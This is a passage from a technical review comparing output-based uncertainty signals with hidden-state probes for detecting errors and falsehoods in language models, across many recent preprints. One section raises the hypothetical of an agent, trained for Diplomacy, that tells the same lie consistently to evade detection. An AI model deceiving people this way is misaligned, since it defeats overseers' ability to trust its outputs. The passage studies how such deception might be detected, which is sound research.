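| Misconception: Sydney is the capital | No | Yes | No |
| Role-play: a character who thinks the Earth is flat | No | No | Usually not |
| Deliberate falsehood | No | No | Usually not |

In the first two cases, true answers are stable and the model treats them as true, while false answers are unstable guesses. A model that has mostly accurate information and answers from it will produce mainly these two cases on a trivia test. A probe for any of the targets will then predict the others fairly well, so a high score won't show which target it has learned.

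If a model has the misconception that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe that perfectly detected what the model treats as true would accept "Sydney". To reject that answer, a probe has to learn something from graded examples of the model's mistakes.

Role-play makes the labels ambiguous. If a user asks for a speech by a flat-earther, "The Earth is flat" is false about the world but a correct response to the request. A truth probe should therefore flag a sentence that a grader checking whether the response suits the request should accept. The experiments with Alice show that a probe can track a character's view instead of the facts the researcher wanted.

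The possibility of deliberate falsehoods motivated the latent-knowledge agenda. Burns and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which lying can help players win. Such an agent could tell the same lie every time with high token probability, so measures of output uncertainty might miss it. An accuracy probe trained on honest mistakes might also miss it if the probe had learned to recognise signs of ignorance. A probe or other signal based only on what the model treats as true could detect the lie, but it would miss misconceptions, because the model treats those as true.

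### Training on one target and testing on another

Few experiments train a probe on one target and test it on another. Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier on compiled statements and report that it also performed well on sentences a model had generated, half of them true and half false. The semantic entropy probes were trained to predict how much a model's answers vary in meaning, and on new tasks they predicted errors better than probes trained on correctness. Both results show that the targets overlap on ordinary factual questions. Neither experiment included role-play or deliberate lies, where the targets should differ.

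By this point, error prediction and truth probing shared most of their methods. Both used small classifiers on hidden states, and both compared them with token probabilities or with the model's answer when asked whether something was true. Orgad and colleagues used P(True) as a baseline, and discussed calibration papers and truth probes together as evidence that models encode their own errors. The two lines of work also shared some datasets. BoolQ appears in the work on CCS, in the critique by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, and in *Cognitive Dissonance*, while TriviaQA appears in the work on P(IK), semantic entropy and the exact-answer probes.

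Scores from the two lines of work remained hard to compare. Papers on truth probes mostly reported accuracy, usually on sets with roughly equal numbers of true and false statements, where guessing gives 50%. Papers on error prediction mostly reported AUROC on the model's own answers, where the share of correct answers depends on the model. An accuracy of 71% on statements about cities and animals can't be compared directly with an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia answers, even if both come from classifiers on hidden states.

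Researchers now freely use the same methods for both purposes. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) presents Azaria and Mitchell's classifier as a representative hallucination detector, while *LUMOS* (2026) uses it to measure what a model knows. *LUMOS* appends each of four options to a multiple-choice question, uses the classifier to score the hidden state at the end of each text, and counts the highest-scoring option as the model's choice. This use is reasonable, but the classifier learns from labels of what is true in the world, so a wrong choice could reflect either a gap in the model's knowledge or a fault in the classifier.

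A proper crossed experiment would train two probes on the same questions and equal numbers of examples, one using compiled right and wrong answers and the other using answers the model generated. It would test each probe on both kinds of answer, use the lowest logit as a baseline, and report results for consistent errors separately. If the probe trained on compiled answers did well on everything except the consistent errors, that would suggest it had learned what the model treats as true. If it also failed on the model's guesses, it had probably learned to detect the kind of falsehood people write for datasets.

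## Where output signals and internal probes disagree

An output-based signal, such as semantic entropy or token probability, can be confident or uncertain about an answer. A probe's reading of the same answer can be favourable, meaning it scores the answer as probably right, or unfavourable. With a fairly good probe, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Favourable probe reading | Unfavourable probe reading |
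|---|---|---|
| Confident output | The model names Canberra as Australia's capital in every sample. | The model names Sydney in every sample. |
| Uncertain output | Asked for a prime number between 10 and 20, the model answers 11, 13, 17 and 19 equally often. | The model gives a different date each time for an unknown birthday. |

Agreement between the two signals is no guarantee, since a probe that tracks only what the model treats as true would also accept "Sydney".

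When a model answers confidently but a probe flags the answer as wrong, the model may be writing something it doesn't represent as true, as in role-play or a deliberate lie. The answer may also reflect a misconception in the model that the probe has learned to recognise from graded examples. Or the answer may be right and the probe wrong, which can easily be the most common case. Suppose a model gives 1,000 confident answers, of which 950 are right, and a probe flags 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It flags 30 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so only 24% of the flagged answers are wrong.

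When the output is uncertain but the probe predicts a correct answer, the question may just have several right answers. The model's hidden states may also indicate the right answer more strongly than its token probabilities do. In that case a probe could pick the best of several samples, as Orgad and colleagues tried. The probe could also be wrong.

How often the signals appear to disagree depends on the cut-offs for "confident" and "favourable". A probe whose scores are consistently too low will disagree with many confident answers, even if it ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. Most of the comparisons below use AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off.

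### Probes on common misconceptions

The clearest advantage for probes comes from TruthfulQA, which supplies right and wrong answers to its 817 questions. *The Confidence Manifold* trains a logistic regression on the hidden state at the end of each answer and tests it on answers to other questions. The AUROCs for four models were:

| Signal | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 Medium (355M) | Mistral (7B) | Qwen2 (7B) |
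|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Token entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| CCS (no labels) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Probe | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

P(True) is the fairest comparison with the probe because both score a particular answer. It did badly even in the 7-billion-parameter models, as one would expect if a model that has learned a misconception also rates it as true when asked.

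A second experiment compared P(True) with a simpler internal measure on four datasets. This measure reduces each hidden state to a few dimensions, chosen with the help of labels, and finds the average position of the right answers and of the wrong ones. An answer scores higher the closer it lies to the "right" average relative to the "wrong" one. The AUROCs for the Qwen2 model were:

| Signal | TruthfulQA | SciQ (science) | FEVER (factual claims) | CSQA (common sense) |
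|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.477 | 0.952 | 0.931 | 0.925 |
| Internal measure | 0.929 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.914 |

On the three ordinary datasets, asking the model worked almost as well as reading its hidden states, and on CSQA it worked slightly better. So the probe's advantage is mostly confined to misconceptions. The size of that advantage is also uncertain, because P(True) for the same model on TruthfulQA is 0.64 in the first experiment and 0.48 in the second. Both experiments used answers written by people, not by the model. The paper is a preprint and has not been replicated.

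### Doubt or a learned pattern

The probe was trained on labelled misconceptions, so it could have learned features they share, such as being familiar sayings or dramatic claims. It may therefore flag a confident answer of "Sydney" even if the model has no internal doubt about it.

Probes trained only on TruthfulQA transferred poorly to other datasets, which suggests that they had not found a general signal of doubt. Across eight models, their average AUROCs on SciQ, CSQA and FEVER were only 0.39 to 0.66. On HaluEval, another set of right and wrong answers, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, so they ranked the answers backwards more often than not. Probes trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98 or higher on it.

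GPT-2, the smallest model, gives another reason for suspicion. It has 124 million parameters and stores few facts. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset, using eight dimensions of its hidden states, scored 0.63 on SciQ and 0.61 on CSQA, but 0.77 on TruthfulQA. It seems unlikely that GPT-2 stores more accurate information about popular myths than about school science. A more natural explanation is that the right and wrong answers in TruthfulQA are written differently enough for even a weak model to represent the difference. The probes also scored 0.79 on FEVER, which may have a similar problem.

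The probe's signal also differs from the uncertainty seen across sampled answers. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that probes trained on semantic entropy failed to separate right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, so if the probe's signal reflects "doubt", that doubt must barely show in the samples.

There is some evidence for a more general signal. Training probes on several datasets and testing them on one left out raised the average AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models (1 to 7 billion parameters). The mixture presumably kept the probes from relying on cues that work in only one dataset. Probes on GPT-2 and its larger versions barely improved, as one would expect if they had little else to use.

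The Qwen2 model made fewer errors on TruthfulQA when the probe's direction was added to its hidden states (an error rate of 0.52) than when it was subtracted (0.61). Random directions had almost no effect. However, the test counted an answer as right if it shared more words with the dataset's right answers than with its wrong ones, so some of the improvement could have come from imitating the style of the right answers.

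A more decisive test would train a probe only on ordinary facts and apply it to misconceptions. If the probe flagged the misconceptions, that would be much better evidence of doubt. The paper's transfer results all come from ordinary questions, where P(True) already works. I expect that much of the TruthfulQA probes' success comes from a learned pattern.

 

The distinction may not matter for error detection, because a detector that has learned to recognise misconceptions is useful wherever users ask about them. But the distinction matters for any claim that the model internally represented the correct answer while giving a wrong one, and for predicting whether the detector will work on new kinds of mistakes.

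### Right answers that models rank too low

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) compared internal and external scores by how often each ranked a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question. Pairing answers within a question rules out differences in difficulty between questions. The external scores came from the model's outputs, such as the probability of the answer, and the internal score came from a probe on its hidden states. If an external score ranks 50% of the pairs correctly and the internal score ranks 70% correctly, the relative gap is 40%.

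That figure is the average relative gap across three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, tested on factual questions without any supporting text. For some questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 samples.

Those cases are extreme examples of a favourable probe score paired with an unfavourable output signal. Sampling more answers and using the probe to choose among them wouldn't help, because the right answer never appears in the samples. The probe was trained on graded answers and the output scores weren't, so the 40% gap measures how much better the probe ranks answers. It doesn't directly measure how much knowledge the model has but doesn't express.

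### Commitment to a wrong answer

Output signals are better than internal probes for measuring how firmly a model holds to its answer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, put 4,000 factual questions from PopQA, which covers subjects of varying popularity, to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model gave one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.7, and could reply "I don't know".

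An error counted as uncertain if none of the six answers (one greedy and five sampled) was right and the wrong greedy answer appeared in at most two of the five samples. It counted as confident if the same wrong answer appeared in at least four. The entropy of the first answer token separated the two kinds of error with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

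This comparison favours entropy because the researchers defined the two kinds of error by how often an answer recurs, and token entropy measures nearly the same thing. The probe was trained to predict whether any of the six answers would be right. In both kinds of error none of them is, so the training did not reward separating the two kinds. A probe trained to distinguish them might have done much better.

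The probe predicted its own target better than entropy did, by 0.09 to 0.37 in AUROC, when the test included questions that the models declined to answer. However, declined questions made up 68% to 92% of those with no right answer among the samples, so the probe could do well largely by predicting when the model would say "I don't know". Among wrong answers only, the probe beat entropy in two of the three models, but its AUROC was at most 0.64, and only 33 to 71 errors per model had a right answer among the samples.

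Sadeghi and Becker also pushed the hidden states towards "unknown", using the difference between the average state for questions with no right answer and the average for the rest. The increases in the share of errors that became "I don't know", in percentage points, were:

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Uncertain errors, random push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 44 | 5 | 7 |
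| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 30 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 18 | 2 | 1 |

The confident errors barely changed. This fits the view that when a model keeps repeating a mistake, it has little of the uncertainty that leads it to decline a question. Some other internal signal could still indicate that the answer is wrong.

The same unreplicated preprint suggests that a model may not use everything a probe detects. The direction that best separated true TruthfulQA answers from false ones was not very effective at changing the model's preference between them. Steering along it had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, when both were scaled to disturb unrelated text equally.

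### Detecting a bad premise without predicting failure

A probe can also be very accurate at predicting something other than whether the answer is right. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026). The prompt included answers to earlier steps, and in some versions one of these was wrong, such as 37 for 3 × 12. They tested Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode on and off.

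| Model | Probe: is the context corrupted? | Best output signal: is the context corrupted? | Probe: does the corruption cause a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 (4B), reasoning off | 0.993 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 (4B), reasoning on | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The probe detected corrupted contexts almost perfectly, but its AUROC for predicting failure was at chance. Both can be true because a model that detects a wrong value may still copy it, or may recalculate it. The failure test also used only corrupted problems, and the probe had flagged nearly all of them, so its scores were likely to be similar across the test.

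An answer counts as a failure only if the model solves the clean version of the problem and gets the corrupted version wrong. If it gets both wrong, the case counts as a non-failure. The models solved at most 31% of the clean problems, so most of their wrong answers were in the non-failure group. The result shows that the probe couldn't predict when corruption would turn a right answer into a wrong one, but hidden states might still be useful for predicting wrong answers in general.

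It is also unclear how much the probe's signal depends on arithmetic. Most of the improvement over chance, about 0.4 in AUROC, was already present after the first layer, which seems too early for the model to have redone the calculation. The probe may partly rely on a simpler cue. But it does more than memorise each kind of planted error, since probes also detected kinds left out of their training, with AUROCs above 0.91.

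The outputs gave little indication of errors. The four variants without reasoning each answered 258 problems and never hedged. When Goel and colleagues asked the models for their confidence on a numerical scale, the answers collapsed to the two ends of the scale, and the error rates at the two ends were indistinguishable. The usual output signals also predicted failure poorly. For the Llama models, average token log-probability had an AUROC of about 0.41.

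Regenerating the corrupted step reduced the share of problems that the probe flagged from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy didn't improve by a similar amount. This isn't surprising, because the models failed most of the problems even without a planted error. The result comes from another unreplicated preprint, and it would be worth repeating the experiment with models that can usually solve the problems when no error is planted.

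### Using the disagreement as a score

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) used disagreement itself to predict errors. They tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters on a task whose answers are in the prompt. Each prompt lists eight nouns, each with a randomly assigned action word, followed by 64 random tokens, and then asks which action belongs to one of the nouns. The pairs change every time, so a model can't have learned a misconception about them.

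The probe chooses among 25 action words. On questions that a model got wrong, the probe found the right word about 32% of the time on average across 14 models, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight words in the prompt. The other two models made too few errors to measure. The probe's choice also changed appropriately when the researchers asked about a different noun with the same list, so it wasn't just picking the latest word.

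To predict errors, they multiplied the probe's confidence in its choice by 1 if it matched the model's answer and by −1 if it didn't:

| Probe's choice | Probe's confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the output | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Same as the output | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Different from the output | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Different from the output | 0.9 | −0.9 |

A low score predicts an error. The score needs a sign because the probe's high-confidence prediction may contradict the model's answer. Without the sign, the probe's confidence predicted errors no better than the model's own confidence did, with a difference in AUROC of 0.003.

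The signed score's average gains in AUROC over three output signals were:

| Compared with | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Margin between the model's top two logits | 0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
| Agreement among 16 sampled answers | 0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| Entropy over the possible answers | 0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |

The comparison with entropy matters most because entropy needs no probe and no extra samples. The data don't show a clear gain over entropy. The advantage over the logit margin, however, held when the vocabulary and the distracting text changed in a separate test on six models.

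When a question has only two possible answers, the signed score adds nothing to p, the probability the probe gives the model's answer, because both rank answers in the same order. The score is p when the probe and the model agree and p − 1 when they disagree, so it always rises with p. The score is also hard to use on open questions, where a probe can rate an answer but has no list of alternatives to choose from.

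Ravulapalli and colleagues then pushed the hidden state from the model's answer towards the probe's choice whenever the two differed. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 16.8 points on average, although in the worst case one model kept only 64% of its originally right answers. The accuracy gain is better evidence than decoding alone that the models held usable information about the right answer.

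The preprint is under review. It includes a separate reimplementation on eight more models, which reproduced the probe and disagreement results on an easier version of the task. The intervention results were weaker. In the four models outside the Pythia family, the intervention corrected at most 19% of errors, and even pushing towards the known right answer corrected at most 38%.

### Whether to combine the signals

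If output signals and probes miss different errors, using both should help. The gain depends on how closely their scores are correlated among right answers and among wrong ones. Suppose each signal's scores follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, and let d be the distance between the centres, measured in standard deviations. Then AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For signals with distances d₁ and d₂ and a correlation of ρ, the best weighted sum has

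d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂)/(1 − ρ²)

If the output signal has an AUROC of 0.75 and the probe 0.80, combining them gives 0.86 when they are uncorrelated, 0.81 when their correlation is 0.5, and no improvement over the probe alone when it is 0.8. A substantial correlation is likely because output signals and probes both respond to how familiar a question is.

The gains that Liu and colleagues, Phillips and colleagues, and Kirin measured were mostly small or inconsistent, as this would suggest.

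Combining output signals with a probe is most useful when errors include both guesses, which entropy catches, and repeated mistakes, which a suitable probe may catch. On misconceptions alone, the output signals in *The Confidence Manifold* were so close to chance that they could add little to the probe. On the paper's ordinary questions, P(True) left little room for improvement. A fixed weighting can also make predictions worse on new material, because a probe that should get most of the weight on TruthfulQA may rank answers no better than chance elsewhere.

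The signals can also serve as alternative triggers for an intervention. Sadeghi and Becker tried pushing a model towards "unknown" only on questions flagged by the probe, or only on those with high token entropy. The aim was to keep the new abstentions on uncertain errors while losing fewer right answers:

| Model and trigger | Share of useful abstentions kept | Share of lost right answers remaining |
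|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, probe | 65% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, entropy | 90% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5, probe | 84% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5, entropy | 76% | 43% |

The probe was the better trigger for Qwen on both measures. For Llama, the choice depends on how much losing a right answer matters. Without a trigger, the push made Gemma lose only five right answers out of 644, so neither trigger could prevent many losses.

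## How much of the gap is hidden knowledge

A probe may separate right answers from wrong ones better than a model's output does because the model holds knowledge it doesn't express, because the cut-off between YES and NO is badly placed, or because the labels are faulty. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) traced most of one very large gap between probe and output to the cut-off.

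### A model that always answers YES

Qwen3 0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, was given a list of premises and a candidate conclusion and had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half were made by taking a valid conclusion and changing its meaning with one edit, usually by reversing a claim and sometimes by swapping two names.

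The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Listing the options in the other order made no difference. But its logit margin (YES minus NO) tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. A probe on a middle layer reached 0.964. The conclusions came from 30 forms of argument, and the researchers always tested the probe on a form that its training data didn't include.

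A model that has to choose between YES and NO answers YES if the margin is above zero. Here the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and even the invalid conclusions had positive margins. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 3.6 and 3.1, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.7 and 2.3. The margins rank the valid conclusions above the invalid ones, but the model answers YES to all four. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 2.9 would make every answer right.

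Villuri and colleagues fitted a cut-off to graded answers on 29 forms of argument and applied it to the thirtieth, repeating this for each form. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. The fitted cut-off was about 2.93, which means answering YES only when YES has at least 95% of the combined probability of YES and NO.

No other cut-off would have done much better. The average margins for valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart. If both sets of margins are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, that gives an AUROC of 0.888 and a maximum accuracy of 80.5%. The remaining mistakes occur because some invalid conclusions have higher margins than some valid ones, which moving the cut-off can't change.

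The correction doesn't need graded answers if the user knows what share of the conclusions is valid. Putting the cut-off at the median margin also gave 81.0%, because exactly half were valid. In ordinary use, the user usually doesn't know the share. If only 10% of the conclusions were valid, a cut-off at the median would still accept half of all the conclusions, so at least 40% of the answers would be wrong.

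### Worked examples and changes of prompt

Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to between 81% and 82%, almost the same as with the fitted cut-off. Villuri and colleagues compared the margins of the same trials with and without the examples. The examples helped mainly by centring the margins on zero, lowering the average from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. They also changed the order of some trials (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.79), but AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893.

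The model scored 90.2% when it reasoned at length before answering, well above what any cut-off on the original margins could achieve. Reasoning probably added new computation, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

The researchers also tested five models from three families while varying the wording of the question, the answer words and the order of the options. In the 90 combinations where the answer words had a natural meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), but the AUROC of the margin varied much less. So a model that fails a yes-or-no test under one prompt may still rank the answers well.

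A cut-off fitted for one wording worked only partly for another. Accuracy was 77% to 83% when the two wordings had similar average margins, but 63% to 75% when the averages differed by about two standard deviations. A user who changes the prompt should fit the cut-off again.

Preference training didn't create the problem. The base 0.6-billion-parameter model already had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, while the base 4-billion-parameter model's average margin was close to zero.

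### Telling a bad cut-off from missing knowledge

If a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the margin with a probe can suggest why:

| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Move the cut-off |
| Concealed | Near chance | High | Read or change the hidden states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Improve the model or let it reason |

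A model can fall between these extremes. The smallest Qwen3 model, for example, was mostly miscalibrated on the logic test but also showed a little concealment. "Absent" means only that a simple probe found nothing, so a more complex one might still succeed.

To check that probes don't always find a gap, Villuri and colleagues built a task on which the model should fail. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes several moves, and the candidate answer gives its final position. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves. A classifier that saw only the candidate performed at chance (AUROC 0.500), so it found nothing in the candidates themselves that separated true from false.

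For paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. Both are close to the chance level of 0.5, which suggests a near absence of knowledge. For two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704, which looks more like concealment than miscalibration. This gap of 0.118 is larger than any in the logic test, so the paper's general conclusion that the hidden remainder is "thin" depends on giving more weight to the logic test.

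### The probe's remaining advantage

On the logic test, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank as the models grew:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC, margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
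| Probe's advantage in AUROC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The probe's advantage over the margin fell by about nine-tenths from the smallest model to the largest, mostly because the margin became nearly perfect. In the smallest model, the margin misordered 11.3% of pairs of valid and invalid conclusions, and the probe's error rate was about two-thirds lower. In the largest, the margin misordered only 2.0%, and the probe's error rate was still about 40% lower. That benefit is small in absolute terms, and its 95% interval barely excludes zero.

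The 4-billion-parameter model made 82 mistakes, and the probe gave the right verdict on 52 of them (63.4%). But overall the probe gave only about 22 more right answers than the model (95.0% accuracy), so it must have been wrong on about 30 conclusions that the model judged correctly.

Part of the probe's success also comes from spotting implausible sentences. Reversing a claim often makes it sound odd, and a probe can learn this from labelled examples. In the smallest model, a probe trained without the premises had an AUROC of 0.817, and one trained with them had 0.962. When the edit swapped roles within a sentence and kept the same words, AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. So the model did represent whether the conclusion followed, but the probe, unlike the margin, could also learn from training what false conclusions in this test look like.

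The evidence is limited to synthetic tasks in English with single-word answers, and to models with at most 8 billion parameters. A bad cut-off can explain why answers are less accurate than a probe, but it doesn't affect rankings, and so can't change AUROC. It therefore can't explain the probes' lead on TruthfulQA or the 40% relative gap in *Inside-Out*, because both comparisons concern rankings. Villuri and colleagues go too far in suggesting that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the logits.

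### Clues in the answer itself

They also had the models write conclusions instead of judging them, a task closer to those in most error-prediction studies. Two language models graded the conclusions and agreed at least 99% of the time. They then used a classifier to predict correctness from ten visible features of the answer, such as length, format and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier's AUROC under strict grading was 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the hidden states. Under lenient grading, the figures were 0.970 and 0.837.

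This was because the models usually failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, which any reader could see. Four features related to the problem's difficulty also beat every probe on new material when predictions were made before the model wrote anything. A probe's success in this kind of test is therefore evidence of hidden information only if the probe beats the visible features, although the hidden states may still have contained something useful.

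With labels from a keyword rule, the ten features and the probe scored about the same, at 0.870 and 0.856. But the rule counted 15.7% of the answers as correct, whereas strict grading counted 5.5%, so at least 65% of the answers the rule accepted were wrong by the stricter standard. A probe trained on such labels can learn to recognise answers with the expected vocabulary. It will also appear to work on new forms of argument, because the keyword rule makes the same mistakes there.

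### When the grader is wrong

Many studies grade short answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, even if other words come between them. The usual score, F1, combines the share of the answer's words that are in this sequence with the share of the reference's words that are. Studies commonly count an answer as correct if its F1 is above 0.3.

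If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", only one of the model's six words matches, so F1 is 0.29 and the rule rejects the answer even though it is correct. If the reference is "KRAS G12C" and the model writes "KRAS G12D", F1 is 0.5 and the rule accepts the wrong mutation.

Random grading errors distort a comparison between detectors less than errors that follow a pattern. If a test has equal numbers of right and wrong answers and 10% of the labels are flipped at random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 will score 0.82, and one with 0.70 will score 0.66. Both scores are too low, but the detectors are still ranked correctly.

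Suppose a grader rejects 40% of the correct long answers and makes no other mistakes. Half of the answers are long, and long and short answers are equally likely to be correct. Length then doesn't predict correctness, but a detector that scores short answers higher will have an AUROC of 0.60 against the grader's labels.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that the ranking of detectors will be biased if a detector's scores and the grader's mistakes depend on the same thing. Length is one example, because it affects sequence probability. The paper compared eight uncertainty methods using seven graders, four datasets and four models, and found that the order of the methods changed with the grader. Predicting errors from length alone did well under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last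 under graders that were language models.

People also rated 450 of the answers, with four ratings each, and the language-model graders agreed most closely with those ratings. This is a good reason to distrust older rankings based on word overlap, including the short-answer comparisons between entropy probes and accuracy probes. Santilli and colleagues warn that a language-model grader can create a similar bias if the same model also supplies the uncertainty score.

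*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports how much the choice of grader can affect results. For a Mistral model's answers to real Google searches, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o mini. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower figure; relative to the starting value, the drop is 31%. The AUROC of semantic entropy, averaged over three datasets, changed less. It fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for a Llama model.

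Length remained a strong predictor in this study even with GPT-4o mini as the grader. With examples in the prompt, length alone had an average AUROC of 0.693 for Mistral, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy. This seems to conflict with the result of Santilli and colleagues. The difference may arise because *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal is often longer than a name or a date, so length would partly distinguish refusals from answers.

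### How detectors rank across tasks

The best detector depends on the task and the model, even when the answers and grader are the same. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. All detectors scored the same answers, and methods that needed repeated answers used the same samples.

On Qwen3 8B, detectors that used only text had an average AUROC of 0.606, compared with 0.646 for those that used token probabilities and 0.650 for those that used internal states. On Llama 3.2 3B, all three averages were between 0.659 and 0.665. These averages are a poor measure of what internal access can do because they mix strong and weak methods. On the Llama model, one internal method averaged 0.755, while CCS, which searches for truth without labels, averaged 0.567.

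Individual methods show more. The next table compares perplexity, a version of P(True), and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on hidden states:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B: perplexity, P(True), classifier | Qwen3 8B: perplexity, P(True), classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.76, 0.72, 0.81 | 0.67, 0.77, 0.81 |
| Calling software tools | 0.83, 0.63, 0.93 | 0.79, 0.79, 0.90 |
| Code | 0.64, 0.69, 0.71 | 0.58, 0.65, 0.60 |
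| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.69, 0.50, 0.68 | 0.60, 0.54, 0.64 |

The classifier clearly beat the simpler signals on tool calls and beat them by less on question answering. On code and multilingual questions, it sometimes lost to one of them. P(True) did nearly as well as the classifier on Qwen's question answering but was useless on Llama's multilingual answers.

Besides having access to hidden states, the classifier was trained on graded answers from each dataset, while perplexity and P(True) used no training labels. A logistic regression on several output signals, trained on the same answers, would have been a fairer comparison. GPT-4o mini graded every task, including code, where running tests would have been more reliable.

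*OpenHalDet* also measures how much compute each method uses. Repeated sampling was always among the more compute-intensive methods, and how much accuracy it added varied by task. On Llama 3.2 3B, methods that reused a single answer's probabilities or hidden states sometimes did about as well with much less compute.

### The case for internal access

The strongest argument for internal access is that the probe keeps some of its lead even when the cut-off is set correctly. The remaining lead was small in the logic test and larger in the easier maze task. Neither a new threshold nor median-centring can recover an ordering that the margin doesn't contain.

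Some failures that can't be fixed by moving the threshold can still be fixed without a probe. When the prompt asked for "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the margin of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had an AUROC of 0.03 with the options in one order, so its ranking was almost completely backwards. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.97, and a few graded answers would show that they need reversing.

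The 8-billion-parameter model's low free-answer accuracy is even easier to fix. In 113 of 1,200 trials, its reply contained neither YES nor NO. Forcing a choice between the two raised its accuracy from 84.8% to 94.3% without access to its hidden states. Of these failures, only the missing ranking information is a reason to examine a model's hidden states.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports results from a task with about 50 possible answers. When the model chose the wrong value, a probe on the final layer found the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. A single cut-off between two words couldn't fix these errors. However, the output might still have contained the answer if the right value often had the second-highest logit, so the probe should be compared with the model's whole ranking.

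A model's own hidden states may also contain information that another model's don't. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or those of a different model reading the same question. On complete sets of factual questions, the AUROC of probes using the model's own states ranged from 0.014 below the best alternative to 0.021 above it.

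Like Kadavath and colleagues, Ashuach and colleagues looked separately at questions that only one of two models got right, which were about 20% of the factual questions. On such questions from two trivia datasets, a model's own states gave an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 for all four models tested. No such advantage appeared in mathematics.

This is better evidence of private information than the overall scores, but it exaggerates the practical value of that information. If another model's states partly reveal that model's own success, they are misleading whenever one model succeeds and the other fails. The test therefore puts the outside probe at a disadvantage it wouldn't have on ordinary questions.

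### Baselines for a fair comparison

A fair test starts with the model's logits and fits their error predictions to the same graded answers used to train the probe. For yes-or-no questions, this means reporting the AUROC of the logit margin and its accuracy with a fitted cut-off. For open questions, researchers should train a classifier on token probabilities, agreement among samples and stated confidence. They can then add the hidden states as inputs and measure how much the predictions improve.

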